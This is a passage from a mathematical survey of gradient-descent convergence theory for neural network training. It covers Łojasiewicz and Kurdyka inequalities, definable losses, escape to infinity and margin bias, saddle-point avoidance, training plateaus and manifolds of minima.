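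Mahony, Absil and Andrews (2004), in *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*, give an explicit formula with the spiral inside the circle. In polar coordinates r and φ, let u = 1/(1 − r²). For r < 1 the loss is

L = e^(−u) [1 − a sin(φ − u)],  a = 4r⁴/(4r⁴ + (1 − r²)⁴),

and for r ≥ 1 it is zero. Near the circle L has derivatives of every order. On the curve φ = u the sine vanishes, and the flow equations reduce to dφ/dr = du/dr, so a path that starts on this curve stays on it. As r approaches 1, u tends to infinity, and therefore so does the angle φ. The loss and the gradient tend to zero and the path stays inside the unit disc, but it has no limit.

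Along the path the loss is e^(−φ), so each turn divides it by e^(2π), about 535. Each turn also takes about 535 times as long as the one before, so any run of practical length would look as if it had converged. The example matters more for proofs than for practice. Mahony and Absil remark in their talk that descent algorithms converge to single points in practice and that counterexamples are rare.

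### Łojasiewicz's inequality

The Mexican hat is smooth but not real analytic: at points of the unit circle, its Taylor series is zero while the function is not. Stanisław Łojasiewicz showed in the 1960s that an analytic loss cannot be so flat in relation to its height. Near any critical point θ* of such a loss there are constants c > 0 and μ, with 1/2 ≤ μ < 1, for which

‖∇L(θ)‖ ≥ c|L(θ) − L(θ*)|^μ.

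For L(x) = xᵖ with p even, μ is 1 − 1/p, which is 1/2 for a parabola and 3/4 for a quartic. Flatter minima have μ closer to 1. On the spiral of the Mexican hat, the gradient's length is approximately L, which would require μ = 1.

In the 1980s Łojasiewicz proved that every bounded gradient-flow trajectory of an analytic loss has finite length and converges. Mahony and colleagues set out the proof.

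1. A bounded trajectory θ(t) comes arbitrarily close to some point θ* at arbitrarily late times. The loss never rises, so it decreases to L(θ*). Subtract a constant from the loss to make this value 0. Since the gradient tends to zero, θ* is a critical point.
2. Unless the trajectory is at rest, L stays positive. Within some distance ρ of θ* the inequality holds, and the chain rule gives d/dt L^(1−μ) = −(1 − μ)L^(−μ)‖∇L‖² ≤ −c(1 − μ)‖∇L‖.
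3. The speed of the flow is ‖∇L‖. Integrating from time t₁ onward therefore shows that the path still to come has length at most L(θ(t₁))^(1−μ) / (c(1 − μ)), as long as it remains within ρ of θ*.
4. Choose t₁ so late that θ(t₁) lies within ρ/2 of θ* and the bound on the remaining length is below ρ/2. The path is then too short to leave the neighbourhood, so the bound holds for all later times.
5. A path of finite length has a limit. The limit is θ*, because the path keeps coming back close to it.

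*Information Geometry of Gradient Flows* (2026) uses the theorem in this way to show that trajectories of two matrix flows with polynomial losses converge to a single critical point, rather than only approaching the set of critical points.

The inequality also gives convergence rates. Since dL/dt = −‖∇L‖² ≤ −c²L^(2μ), the loss and the distance to θ* both decay exponentially when μ = 1/2. When μ > 1/2, the loss decays at least as fast as t^(−1/(2μ−1)), and the distance at least as fast as t^(−(1−μ)/(2μ−1)).

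On L(x) = x⁴/4, where μ = 3/4, the distance bound is of order 1/√t, and the exact solution x₀/√(1 + 2x₀²t) decays at that rate. Starting from x = 1, the flow reaches 0.01 at t ≈ 5,000, compared with t ≈ 4.6 on the parabola x²/2. Gradient descent on the quartic with η = 0.1 takes about 50,000 steps. The linear stability test is inconclusive for the quartic because the second derivative at the minimum is zero.

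### From the flow to the iterates

Absil, Mahony and Andrews (2005), in the journal article of the same title, extended the theorem to algorithms that take discrete steps. Their main condition is that for some σ > 0, every step satisfies

L(θₖ) − L(θₖ₊₁) ≥ σ‖∇L(θₖ)‖ ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖.

For gradient descent with η < 2/K, the descent lemma gives this condition with σ = 1 − Kη/2. On an analytic loss, the iterates then either converge to a single critical point or move off to infinity. The theorem does not require minima to be isolated, so it covers losses with a manifold of minima. Absil and his coauthors later corrected a separate proposition about local minima in the article. Its proof overlooked that a large step can carry an iterate out of the neighbourhood to a point of lower loss.

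A path of finite length could still spiral into its limit. René Thom conjectured that this does not happen on analytic losses, where the direction from the limit to the moving point should converge, and Kurdyka, Mostowski and Parusiński proved it. Gruen constructed a smooth, non-analytic loss on which a flow path of finite length does spiral. Its angle grows like ln ln(1/r), where r is the distance to the limit. The path starts at r = 1/2 and completes its first full turn at r ≈ 10⁻¹⁶¹, so here too the spiral would not show up in any computation.

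### Definable losses

Analyticity is a stronger condition than the argument needs. In 1998 Krzysztof Kurdyka replaced it with definability in an o-minimal structure. Such a structure is a collection of sets that contains the graphs of addition and multiplication and is closed under unions, complements, products and projections. The key requirement is that every set in the collection that lies on the real line is a finite union of points and intervals. A function is definable if its graph belongs to the collection. The sine function on the whole line is not definable, because it has infinitely many isolated zeros. The Mexican hat is not definable either, because it also oscillates infinitely many times.

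In place of a power of the loss, Kurdyka's inequality uses an increasing function ψ with ψ(0) = 0. Near a critical point with L(θ*) = 0, and where L is positive, it states that

ψ′(L(θ)) ‖∇L(θ)‖ ≥ 1.

Łojasiewicz's inequality is the case ψ(s) = s^(1−μ)/(c(1 − μ)). The same proof shows that the path has finite length, and ψ(L) bounds the remaining length. On the Mexican hat, ψ′(s) would have to be about 1/s. The integral of 1/s down to zero is infinite, so no such ψ exists.

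Gradient flow on a definable loss can converge more slowly than any power law. For example, the function e^(−1/x²), set to 0 at x = 0, is definable, and its flow converges to 0, but only about as fast as 1/√(ln t).

Most network losses are definable because compositions of definable functions are definable. *SAD Neural Networks* (Kranz, Gallon and colleagues, 2025) lists the logistic function, hyperbolic tangent, softplus and GELU among the definable activations, and squared error and cross-entropy among the definable losses. GELU, which is common in language models, needs a larger structure than the others because it contains an integral of the Gaussian density. ReLU is also definable, but it is not differentiable at zero.

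### Josz's equivalence theorem

These theorems assume that the trajectory is bounded. For gradient descent that is awkward to check, since a single step can overshoot by any distance. Josz (2023), in *Global convergence of the gradient method for functions definable in o-minimal structures*, showed that it is enough to check the flow. Let L be definable and differentiable with a locally Lipschitz gradient. Then the following are equivalent:

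- For every starting point there are a threshold η̄ > 0 and a bound c such that the iterates stay within distance c of the origin for every choice of step sizes in (0, η̄].
- Every trajectory of gradient flow is bounded.
- For every bounded set of starting points there are η̄ > 0 and c such that the total length of the iterates' path is at most c, for every starting point in the set and every choice of step sizes in (0, η̄].

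If the step sizes have an infinite sum, as constant ones do, finite length implies that the iterates converge to a critical point. If the step sizes also stay above some positive number, the smallest gradient norm so far decreases faster than 1/k, while the descent lemma gives a rate of 1/√k.

The second condition applies even to trajectories that exist only for a finite time. On L(x) = −x⁴/4, every flow trajectory starting at x₀ ≠ 0 reaches infinity at time 1/(2x₀²), so a test limited to trajectories defined for all time would wrongly pass this loss.

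One direction of the proof is short. Over a fixed time, iterates with small enough steps track the flow, so if the flow leaves every ball, the iterates can leave any given ball. For the converse, Josz first shows that the lengths of flow paths starting in a bounded set have a common bound. Every path therefore comes close to a critical point within some common time, and iterates with small enough steps follow it there. If the iterates later leave the neighbourhood, they must have travelled some minimum distance, and by Kurdyka's inequality the loss must have dropped below the critical value by at least some minimum amount. The argument then repeats from the lower level, but only finitely many times, because a definable loss has finitely many critical values.

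The threshold η̄ has to depend on the set of starting points. The two-valley loss satisfies Josz's conditions, but reducing the step size moves its period-two orbit outward without removing it, so no single threshold works for every starting point. The theorem also gives no practical value for η̄.

Josz applies the theorem to matrix factorization, which seeks matrices X and Y whose product XYᵀ approximates a given matrix M. The loss is L(X, Y) = ‖XYᵀ − M‖², where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Its gradient has no global Lipschitz constant, and rescaling X against Y, as with the layers of a linear network, can make the parameters huge without changing the loss. Gradient flow obeys

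dX/dt = −2(XYᵀ − M)Y,  dY/dt = −2(XYᵀ − M)ᵀX.

Differentiating XᵀX − YᵀY and substituting these equations gives zero, so this matrix is a conserved quantity. Call its constant value C. Expanding ‖XᵀX − YᵀY‖² and rearranging gives

‖XᵀX‖² + ‖YᵀY‖² = ‖C‖² + 2‖XYᵀ‖².

Since the loss never rises along the flow, ‖XYᵀ‖ is at most ‖M‖ plus the initial value of ‖XYᵀ − M‖. The right side is therefore bounded, and so are X and Y. By the theorem, gradient descent with small enough steps converges to a critical point from any start, and for almost every start that point is a global minimum. In the one-by-one case C is x² − y², and because C stays constant along the flow, the parameters cannot go to infinity along the hyperbola with x growing as y shrinks.

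Josz also lists linear networks and some networks with sigmoid activations as cases where the flow is bounded. *The geometry of monarch matrix approximation* (2026) finds a similar conserved quantity when the product of two factors has a prescribed structure.

### Escape to infinity

For many other networks, the flow is unbounded. Kranz and colleagues proved that gradient flow has only two possible outcomes for a fully connected network whose activation and loss functions are differentiable and definable, with locally Lipschitz gradients. Either the parameters converge to a critical point, or their norm tends to infinity while the loss converges.

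Classification is the standard example of escape. Suppose that a linear classifier predicts the label y = ±1 of an example x from the sign of w · x, and that some w classifies every training example correctly, so that the data are linearly separable. Doubling such a w lowers the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)) on every example, so no finite w attains the minimum. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent nevertheless converges in direction: w/‖w‖ tends to the direction that maximizes the margin, the smallest distance from a training example to the decision boundary. As w grows, the examples with the smallest values of y w · x account for almost all of the remaining loss, so they determine the direction of further movement. (With large step sizes the early part of training looks quite different.)

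Two examples, (1, 0) and (0, 2), both with label +1, show how slow this is. With the exponential loss e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₂), which has the same tail as the logistic loss, the flow from the origin is

w₁ = ln(1 + t),  w₂ = ½ ln(1 + 4t).

The maximum-margin direction has w₂/w₁ = 0.5. The actual ratio is 0.649 at t = 100, 0.550 at t = 10⁶ and 0.525 at t = 10¹². By t = 10⁶ the loss is already about 10⁻⁶. Soudry and Hoffer's group suggest that this slow drift helps explain why continuing to train can be useful after the training error has reached zero.

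Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that with a fixed step size the margin approaches its maximum only at the rate 1/ln t, where t now counts steps. Step sizes that grow to compensate for the vanishing gradient improve this to (ln t)/√t. They also found that losses with heavy enough tails do not lead to the maximum-margin direction. The direction also depends on the optimizer, as *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) recounts. Adam rescales the gradient using a small constant for numerical stability. With the constant held fixed, the direction of w tends to the same maximum-margin solution, but without it Adam maximizes a margin that measures w by its largest coordinate.

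Deep networks are harder to analyze because their output is not linear in the parameters. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied networks for which multiplying all parameters by c > 0 multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. They proved that once the training loss is low enough, the norm of the parameters grows without bound and a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. Their proof left open whether the direction of the parameters converges or keeps moving among several limit points.

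In *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that the direction θ/‖θ‖ converges under gradient flow if the network is definable. They used Kurdyka's idea with the smoothed margin in place of the loss. The margin rises to a limit, and a function of the gap between the margin and that limit bounds the length of the direction's remaining path. Existing inequalities did not cover the combination of ReLU units and an exponential loss, so Ji and Telgarsky had to prove new ones. Definability is again essential, since a homogeneous version of the Mexican hat has a flow whose direction spirals forever. Scaling a homogeneous network's parameters does not change its decisions, so when the direction converges, the normalized margin of every training example also converges.

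Ji and Telgarsky also used minibatches to train a homogeneous variant of AlexNet and a standard DenseNet to classify CIFAR images. The margins appeared to converge in both, although DenseNet has biases and skip connections that the theorem does not allow. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) has since proved that gradient descent itself converges in direction on a class of nearly homogeneous networks, including ones with residual connections, when training starts from a sufficiently small loss. For two-layer ReLU networks on suitably separated data, *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks for Orthogonally Separable Data* (2025) shows that each neuron's weights grow without bound and align with the maximum-margin direction of one class.

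Regression can also drive parameters to infinity. Write s for the softplus function ln(1 + eˣ). Then

(4/h²)[s(hx) + s(−hx) − 2s(0)] = x² + O(h²),

so two softplus units and a constant approximate x² as closely as one likes, but only as h shrinks and the output weights 4/h² blow up. Kranz and colleagues proved that with enough data and a large enough network, no finite parameters fit a polynomial of degree two or more exactly, for softplus and several other analytic activations. The loss can still come arbitrarily close to zero. Every flow that starts at a sufficiently low loss therefore diverges.

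In their experiments with minibatch training and Adam, the parameter norm grew as the loss fell on polynomials, two partial differential equations and MNIST. These results support divergence but don't prove it, because a finite run can't distinguish divergence from slow convergence to a distant point. Their theorem covers gradient flow, and they have no counterpart for gradient descent because they cannot control the Hessian along an escaping path. Many practitioners add weight decay, a penalty on the squared norm of the parameters, which prevents the escape because the penalized loss always reaches its minimum at a finite point.

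### Kinks

A loss built from ReLU units has no gradient at its kinks. The usual substitute is the Clarke subdifferential, the set of all limits of nearby gradients together with their weighted averages. The velocity of gradient flow is then the negative of some vector in this set. Bounded flow trajectories of definable losses still converge, because the Kurdyka inequality has a version for non-differentiable functions.

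When the gradient is discontinuous, fewer guarantees hold for gradient descent than for gradient flow. On L(x) = |x|, an iterate that starts at 0.3η alternates forever between 0.3η and −0.7η, so the loss rises at every other step. Reducing the step size η shrinks this orbit but does not eliminate it. Neither the descent lemma nor Josz's theorem applies, because both require a locally Lipschitz gradient. An iteration that eventually stays within a single smooth region is unaffected.

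Step sizes that shrink over time remove this orbit, but the iterates can still fail to converge when the flow does. Lai and Song (2025), in *On the diameter of subgradient sequences in o-minimal structures*, cite an example by Rodolfo Ríos-Zertuche in which the flow converges but the iterates with step sizes 1/(k + 1) oscillate. Lai and Song prove that bounded iterates converge to a critical point if the step sizes decrease in proportion to 1/k and the loss is definable in a polynomially bounded structure. In such a structure, every function of a single variable grows no faster than some power. This condition excludes the exponential function on the whole line but not on a bounded region, so the theorem seems to cover the usual training losses. The proof divides the parameter space into smooth pieces, such as the kinks and the regions between them, and follows the projections of the iterates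 onto these pieces.

*On convergence rates of subgradient descent on semialgebraic functions* (Chzhen and Schechtman, 2026) gives another proof of that result and the first convergence rates for constant step sizes in this setting. Near a kink, the iterates bounce from side to side while their projection onto the kink behaves like ordinary gradient descent on the loss restricted to the kink. For the loss (|x| − |y|)², for example, the restriction to the x-axis is x², which is smooth. The rates measure how small the gradient of such a restriction becomes on a nearby piece. They are better when the pieces have fewer distinct dimensions, and for smooth losses they match the classical rates up to constants. With a constant step size, the iterates are only guaranteed to come near critical points, as the orbit on |x| suggests.

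## Can training end at a saddle point?

If the parameters converge, they converge to a critical point, but that point need not be a minimum. The simplest saddle belongs to the loss L(x, y) = (x² − y²)/2, which curves upward along x and downward along y. On this loss gradient descent is the map

x → (1 − η)x,  y → (1 + η)y.

If η < 2 and y starts at exactly 0, the iterates converge to the saddle at the origin. From any other start, each step multiplies y by 1 + η, so the iterates eventually move away from the saddle. With η = 0.1 and y₀ = 10⁻⁶, y passes 1 after 145 steps. The starting points that lead to the saddle form a line, which has zero area, so a starting point drawn from a distribution with a density has probability zero of being on it.

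*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) also discusses the loss x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2, which up to a constant is the two-valley loss in y plus a parabola in x. It has minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a strict saddle at the origin. Under gradient flow, only starts on the x-axis lead to the saddle. Lee and colleagues say the same of gradient descent, but a finite step can also jump onto the axis from elsewhere. With η = 0.1, the new value of y is 1.1y − 0.1y³, which is also zero on the lines y = ±√11. Other lines map onto these two, further lines map onto those, and so on. There are countably infinitely many such lines, so their total area is still zero. A general proof has to account for such jumps.

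### The theorem and its proof

Lee and colleagues proved that if the gradient has a global Lipschitz constant K and η < 1/K, the set of starting points from which gradient descent converges to a given strict saddle has measure zero. The same then holds for any countable set of strict saddles. But losses with symmetries often have curves or surfaces of saddles, and uncountably many sets of measure zero can fill the space, as parallel lines fill a plane.

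Panageas and Piliouras (2016) closed this gap in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*. They also showed that the Lipschitz condition need only hold on an open convex region that G maps into itself. In the last example, the rectangle |x| < 1, |y| < 2 is such a region for η = 1/12, although the gradient has no global Lipschitz constant.

The two groups then collaborated on *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017), which extended the result to other algorithms, such as one that updates a single block of parameters at a time. The proof has four steps.

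1. At a strict saddle θ*, the derivative of G is I − ηH, and a negative eigenvalue λ of H gives the factor 1 − ηλ > 1. The centre-stable manifold theorem, a standard result about dynamical systems, provides a ball B around θ* and a surface W through θ* such that every trajectory that stays in B forever lies in W. The dimension of W is the number of eigenvalues of I − ηH with absolute value at most 1.
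2. Since at least one eigenvalue exceeds 1, W has fewer dimensions than the parameter space and therefore has measure zero.
3. Every strict saddle has such a ball, and countably many of the balls are enough to cover all the strict saddles. A trajectory that converges to a strict saddle eventually enters one of these balls and never leaves it. From some step k onward, it lies in the corresponding surface Wᵢ.
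4. The starting point is therefore one that k steps of G carry into Wᵢ. Suppose that the points G sends into a set of measure zero always form a set of measure zero themselves. Then for each k and i the possible starting points have measure zero, and so does the union over all k and i, because it is countable.

In the quadratic example, W is the x-axis, and step 4 adds nothing when η < 1. In the second example, step 4 adds the extra lines.

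The proof uses the condition η < 1/K twice. The version of the manifold theorem that Lee and colleagues used requires I − ηH to be invertible at the saddle, and step 4 requires that G does not map a region of positive volume to a set of zero volume. If η < 1/K, every eigenvalue of ηH is strictly between −1 and 1, so I − ηH is invertible everywhere. G is also one-to-one, because if G(θ) = G(θ′), then θ − θ′ = η(∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)). The right side has length at most ηK‖θ − θ′‖, and ηK < 1, so θ = θ′.

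Gradient flow needs no such condition, because one can run it backwards, which makes the map that advances every point by one unit of time invertible. Musat and Boumal (2025) note in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* that the theorem therefore also holds for any smooth flow whose trajectories exist for all time.

### Larger steps

Where the Hessian has the eigenvalue 1/η, the factor 1 − ηλ is zero. If this happens throughout a region, a single step can flatten the region onto a surface that leads to a saddle. Schaeffer and McCalla (2019), in *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points*, construct an example,

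L(x, y) = y²/4 − q(y)x²,

where q falls smoothly from 1 for y ≤ 10 to −1 for y ≥ 30. The origin is a strict saddle. For y ≥ 30 the loss is a valley around x = 0 with curvature 2 across it. With η = 1/2, every start in this part of the plane lands exactly on the line x = 0 after one step. It then stays on the line while y shrinks by a quarter per step, and converges to the saddle.

Schaeffer and McCalla proved that gradient descent avoids strict saddles for step sizes η up to 2/K if the points whose Hessian has the eigenvalue 1/η form a set of measure zero that contains no saddle. This condition is hard to check for a particular network. Musat and Boumal proved without it that gradient descent avoids strict saddles at almost every step size for every twice continuously differentiable loss. They assume no Lipschitz constant and put no upper limit on η.

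For step 4, they fix θ and consider the determinant of I − ηH(θ) as a function of η. It is a polynomial whose degree is at most the number of parameters, and it equals 1 at η = 0, so it vanishes for only finitely many η. The pairs (θ, η) with a singular derivative therefore have measure zero, so for almost every η, the points θ with a singular derivative also have measure zero. This is enough to rule out flattening. For step 1, Musat and Boumal use a more general version of the manifold theorem, published in 1977, that does not require an invertible derivative.

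The example with η = 1/2 shows that the words "almost every" are necessary, but a small change in the step size avoids the problem. At η = 0.49, each step in the valley multiplies x by 0.02 instead of 0, so x shrinks but does not vanish, and it grows again near the saddle.

Musat and Boumal also treat step sizes that the algorithm chooses as it goes. A backtracking line search tries a step size η̄ and keeps multiplying it by a fixed factor below 1 until the loss falls far enough. The choice depends on the current point and can jump when that point moves slightly, so the procedure is not a smooth map. Musat and Boumal changed one rule so that, when the gradient is small, the search starts from the last accepted step size instead of η̄. If the iterates converge, the step size eventually stops changing, and steps 1 to 3 apply to the final phase. Each earlier iteration used one of countably many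 maps, so step 4 still works for almost every η̄. The proof does not cover the usual rule, under which every search starts from η̄.

ReLU networks raise a different problem because their loss has no Hessian at a kink. The 2025 theorem of Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar proves step 4 for these networks at almost every step size. This covers strict saddles where the loss is smooth nearby, but a saddle can also lie on a kink. Musat and Boumal cite an example by Damek Davis and Dmitriy Drusvyatskiy in which the gradient is continuous but no smoother. In it, a set of starting points with positive measure converges to a critical point, even though the loss falls quadratically in some direction from that point.

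Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2022), in *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points in the training of shallow ReLU networks*, dealt with kinks in a small model. The network has one input and one hidden layer of N ReLU units, and it learns a straight line of slope a over an interval of length ℓ. Apart from degenerate cases, a critical point that is not a global minimum can only have a loss of

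a²ℓ³/(12(n + 1)⁴), with n even and at most N.

For a = ℓ = 1 and N = 4, the possible values are 1/12, 1/972 and 1/7,500. Cheridito and colleagues proved that, for almost every step size and starting point, if a run's loss converges to a value below 1/972, that value is zero, not 1/7,500. They did not prove that runs get below 1/972.

### Minima that are too sharp

The four steps apply to any critical point where I − ηH has an eigenvalue with absolute value above 1, whether or not it is a saddle. This includes any minimum whose sharpness λ is above 2/η, since 1 − ηλ is then below −1. Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022) used this in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent* to prove that gradient descent converges to such a minimum from almost no starting point, even if the loss is too steep in only one direction. Step 4 is needed because a step from far away could land exactly on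 the minimum despite the instability near it. It shows that this happens only from exceptional starting points.

Ahn and colleagues assumed the property in step 4 and that 1/η is not an eigenvalue of the Hessian at any critical point. Musat and Boumal's general theorem removes both assumptions for almost every η. So for a twice continuously differentiable loss and almost every step size, gradient descent from almost every starting point either fails to converge or converges to a critical point whose Hessian eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 2/η. Only the lower bound holds for gradient flow. On the loss (1 − xy)²/2, the upper bound restricts the limits of gradient descent to the arcs of stable minima, whereas gradient flow can end anywhere on the hyperbola.

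If the step size η is so large that every minimum is too sharp to be stable, gradient descent converges to a minimum from almost no starting point. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar proved that such step sizes exist for every linear network with squared loss, under mild conditions on the data. The global minima of such a network form a smooth manifold, and each nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian tends to infinity as the parameters move outward along it, so each has a positive lowest value on the manifold. Once 2/η drops below that value, all the minima are unstable. For the loss (1 − xy)²/2, they are all unstable when η exceeds 1.

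They also trained nonlinear networks with hidden layers of 32 units to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST. For each step size η, they ran training from many random starts and counted the runs that converged. With GELU activations, squared loss and full-batch training, the share that converged fell as η increased, and no run converged above η = 1. This is also the threshold for the two-parameter network, presumably by coincidence, because the lowest sharpness depends on the network and the data. A second set of runs used ReLU, cross-entropy and minibatches of 64. It is less clear how the theorem applies to these runs, because once a network classifies all the images correctly, cross-entropy has no minimum at finite parameters to converge to.

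### Saddles without negative curvature

The proof fails at a critical point that is not a minimum if the Hessian there has no negative eigenvalue. Musat and Boumal give the example L(x) = x³. If η is at most 1/3, gradient descent converges to 0 from every start between 0 and 1, even though the loss continues to decrease for negative x. These starts fill an interval, so a random start has a positive probability of converging to 0.

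Researchers have shown that all saddles are strict in several problems, including phase retrieval and some forms of low-rank matrix factorization. Cheridito and colleagues list deep linear networks as well, but that cannot be right for every saddle. Take three layers with one unit each, and the loss

L(x, y, z) = (1 − xyz)²/2.

Near the origin the loss is 1/2 − xyz plus smaller terms, so all second derivatives vanish there. The origin is a saddle because xyz takes both signs, but it is not a strict saddle. The origin is also a non-strict saddle in any linear network with three or more layers.

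A non-strict saddle may still attract almost no starting points. In this network, gradient flow keeps x² − y² and y² − z² constant, and both are zero at the origin, so only trajectories starting with |x| = |y| = |z| can converge to it. Such starting points form a set of measure zero. This argument relies on the conserved quantities, and it has no easy general substitute because, as Lee and colleagues point out, finding a descent direction at a critical point with a degenerate Hessian is NP-hard in the worst case.

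The theorem also does not cover starting points chosen to have a special symmetry. On (1 − xy)²/2, the flow from any point with y = −x converges to the saddle at the origin. Similarly, two hidden units that start with identical incoming and outgoing weights have identical gradients and remain identical, so training can settle at a point that is a minimum only among networks with this symmetry. Choosing the initial weights at random avoids such symmetric starts.

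### How long escape takes

A trajectory that leaves a saddle may spend a long time near it first. If the loss has curvature −γ in the escape direction, a small displacement δ grows as δe^(γt) under the flow and takes time ln(1/δ)/γ to reach size 1. On (x² − y²)/2, if y starts uniformly between −1 and 1, the probability that |y| is still below 1 at time T is e^(−T). A single strict saddle is therefore unlikely to delay training for long.

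A chain of saddles can delay gradient descent much longer than a single saddle. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs fairly ordinary losses on which gradient descent from a natural random start needs exponentially many steps. Suppose a trajectory must escape several saddles in turn, each along a different coordinate. Each coordinate shrinks at rate K until its turn comes, then grows at rate γ. After a total time S, the next coordinate has shrunk by a factor of e^(−KS) and needs a further time KS/γ to recover. Each saddle therefore multiplies the total time by about 1 + K/γ. If K = γ, the total time doubles at each saddle, so passing twenty saddles takes over 500,000 times as long as passing the first.

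In this construction the number of saddles grows with the number of parameters, but escape can take exponential time even on a function of two variables. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) describes such a function.

Random noise removes the delay. In 2017 Chi Jin and colleagues proved that if gradient descent adds a small random displacement when the gradient is small, it finds an approximate local minimum in a number of steps that depends only polylogarithmically on the dimension. In the chain of saddles, a random displacement of size δ restores the next coordinate to about that size, so each escape takes about ln(1/δ)/γ and the total time grows only linearly with the number of saddles.

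Minibatch sampling makes the gradient noisy. Liu and Yuan (2023) proved in *Almost Sure Saddle Avoidance of Stochastic Gradient Methods without the Bounded Gradient Assumption* that minibatch training, with or without momentum, almost surely avoids manifolds of strict saddles when the step sizes decrease at a suitable rate. Unlike the deterministic theorem, their result holds from every starting point, but it requires noise of at least some fixed strength in every direction of parameter space. A network with more parameters than training examples does not meet this requirement, because the minibatch gradients at any θ are combinations of the examples' gradients, which are too few to span the space. The noise also disappears wherever every example has zero gradient.

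### Plateaus in training

Small initial weights place a network near a saddle at the start of training. On the loss (1 − xy)²/2, let x = y = ε. The two parameters stay equal under the flow, and their product u = xy obeys du/dt = 2u(1 − u), so

u(t) = 1/(1 + (1/ε² − 1)e^(−2t)).

The product u reaches 1/2 at time ½ ln(1/ε² − 1), which is about ln(1/ε). For ε = 0.001 this is 6.9. The loss starts at 0.5 and is still above 0.4 at t = 5.8, but falls to 0.005 by t = 8.0. Reducing ε to 10⁻⁶ doubles the wait to 13.8, while the time u takes to rise from 0.1 to 0.9 remains 2.2. A long plateau followed by a sudden drop can therefore occur without any change in the data or the step size.

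Plateaus last far longer at non-strict saddles than at strict ones. For a three-layer network with loss (1 − xyz)²/2, starting from x = y = z = ε, early growth follows dx/dt = x² instead of dx/dt = x, and xyz takes a time of about 1/ε to reach 1/2. For ε = 0.001, that is about 1,000 instead of 6.9.

With several things to learn, there can be several plateaus. Consider

L = (4 − x₁y₁)²/2 + (1 − x₂y₂)²/2,

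with all four parameters starting at 0.001. The first product reaches half its target at t = 1.9 and the second at t = 6.9. The loss falls from 8.5 to 0.5, stays between 0.50 and 0.47 from t = 2.5 to t = 5, and then drops to almost zero. During the second plateau the parameters are close to (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) = (2, 2, 0, 0), which is a strict saddle. As ε shrinks, the two waiting times approach ln(1/ε)/4 and ln(1/ε). If one measures time in units of ln(1/ε), the path turns into a sequence of instantaneous jumps from saddle to saddle.

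Arthur Jacot and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that deep linear networks with very small initial weights train in this way in general, passing near a series of saddles at which the product of the weight matrices has higher and higher rank. They proved this for the first part of the path, from the origin to the next saddle. In 2023 Scott Pesme and Nicolas Flammarion gave a proof covering the whole path for gradient flow on diagonal linear networks. In these networks each input has its own pair of weights, as in the example above, but correlations in the data can couple the pairs. In the limit of vanishing initial weights, the flow jumps between saddles until it reaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. Pesme and Flammarion also gave an algorithm that computes the saddles and the jump times.

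*Alternating Gradient Flows*, a 2025 paper by Daniel Kunin and colleagues, extends this description to nonlinear networks. It approximates the training of two-layer networks as two alternating phases. Most units are dormant at first. In one phase, the dormant units compete until one grows large enough to become active. In the other, the active units adjust to reduce the loss. The approximation predicts the order, timing and size of the drops in the loss. For diagonal linear networks, Kunin and colleagues proved that it agrees with gradient flow in the limit of small weights.

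Yedi Zhang, Andrew Saxe and Peter Latham link the same mechanism to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions before complicated ones. A network whose extra units are zero or duplicates of others computes the same function as a smaller network, and a minimum of the smaller network can be a saddle of the larger one. When training moves from one such saddle to the next, it effectively adds units one at a time, so linear networks increase in rank, ReLU networks gain kinks, and attention models gain heads. The exact results mostly assume very small initial weights or special architectures. With larger initial weights, units start to grow at overlapping times, and the plateaus in the loss can merge into a smooth decline.

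## What is a large network's loss surface like, and why does training reach low loss?

Gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a strict saddle, but it could still converge to a local minimum with high loss or to a saddle without negative curvature. Avoiding strict saddles therefore does not alone explain why large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly. Most explanations start from the fact that these networks have more parameters than they need.

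### A manifold of minima

Suppose a network with d parameters has to fit n targets, y₁ to yₙ. Let fᵢ(θ) be the output that should equal yᵢ, and collect the errors fᵢ(θ) − yᵢ in a vector r(θ). The squared loss is L = ‖r‖²/2, and a perfect fit solves n equations in d unknowns. If d is larger than n, the solutions should form a set of dimension d − n, just as one equation in two unknowns usually describes a curve. For example, the loss (1 − xy)²/2 has d = 2 and n = 1, and its minima form a hyperbola.

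Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved this for networks with smooth activations. Let J be the n × d matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If J has rank n at every solution, the implicit function theorem shows that the solutions form a smooth manifold of dimension d − n. The rank condition fails in the example if the target is 0 instead of 1. The minima are then the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin, where J = (y, x) is zero. Changing the target to any small nonzero number replaces the crossing with a smooth hyperbola. Sard's theorem shows that an arbitrarily small change to the targets can always restore the rank condition, so Cooper's result holds for all but exceptional data sets.

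When a network with d parameters can fit n examples with b outputs each, its manifold of minima has dimension d − bn, as *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) points out. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so ten outputs per image give 600,000 targets. A network with a million parameters that can fit them all would therefore have a 400,000-dimensional manifold of minima.

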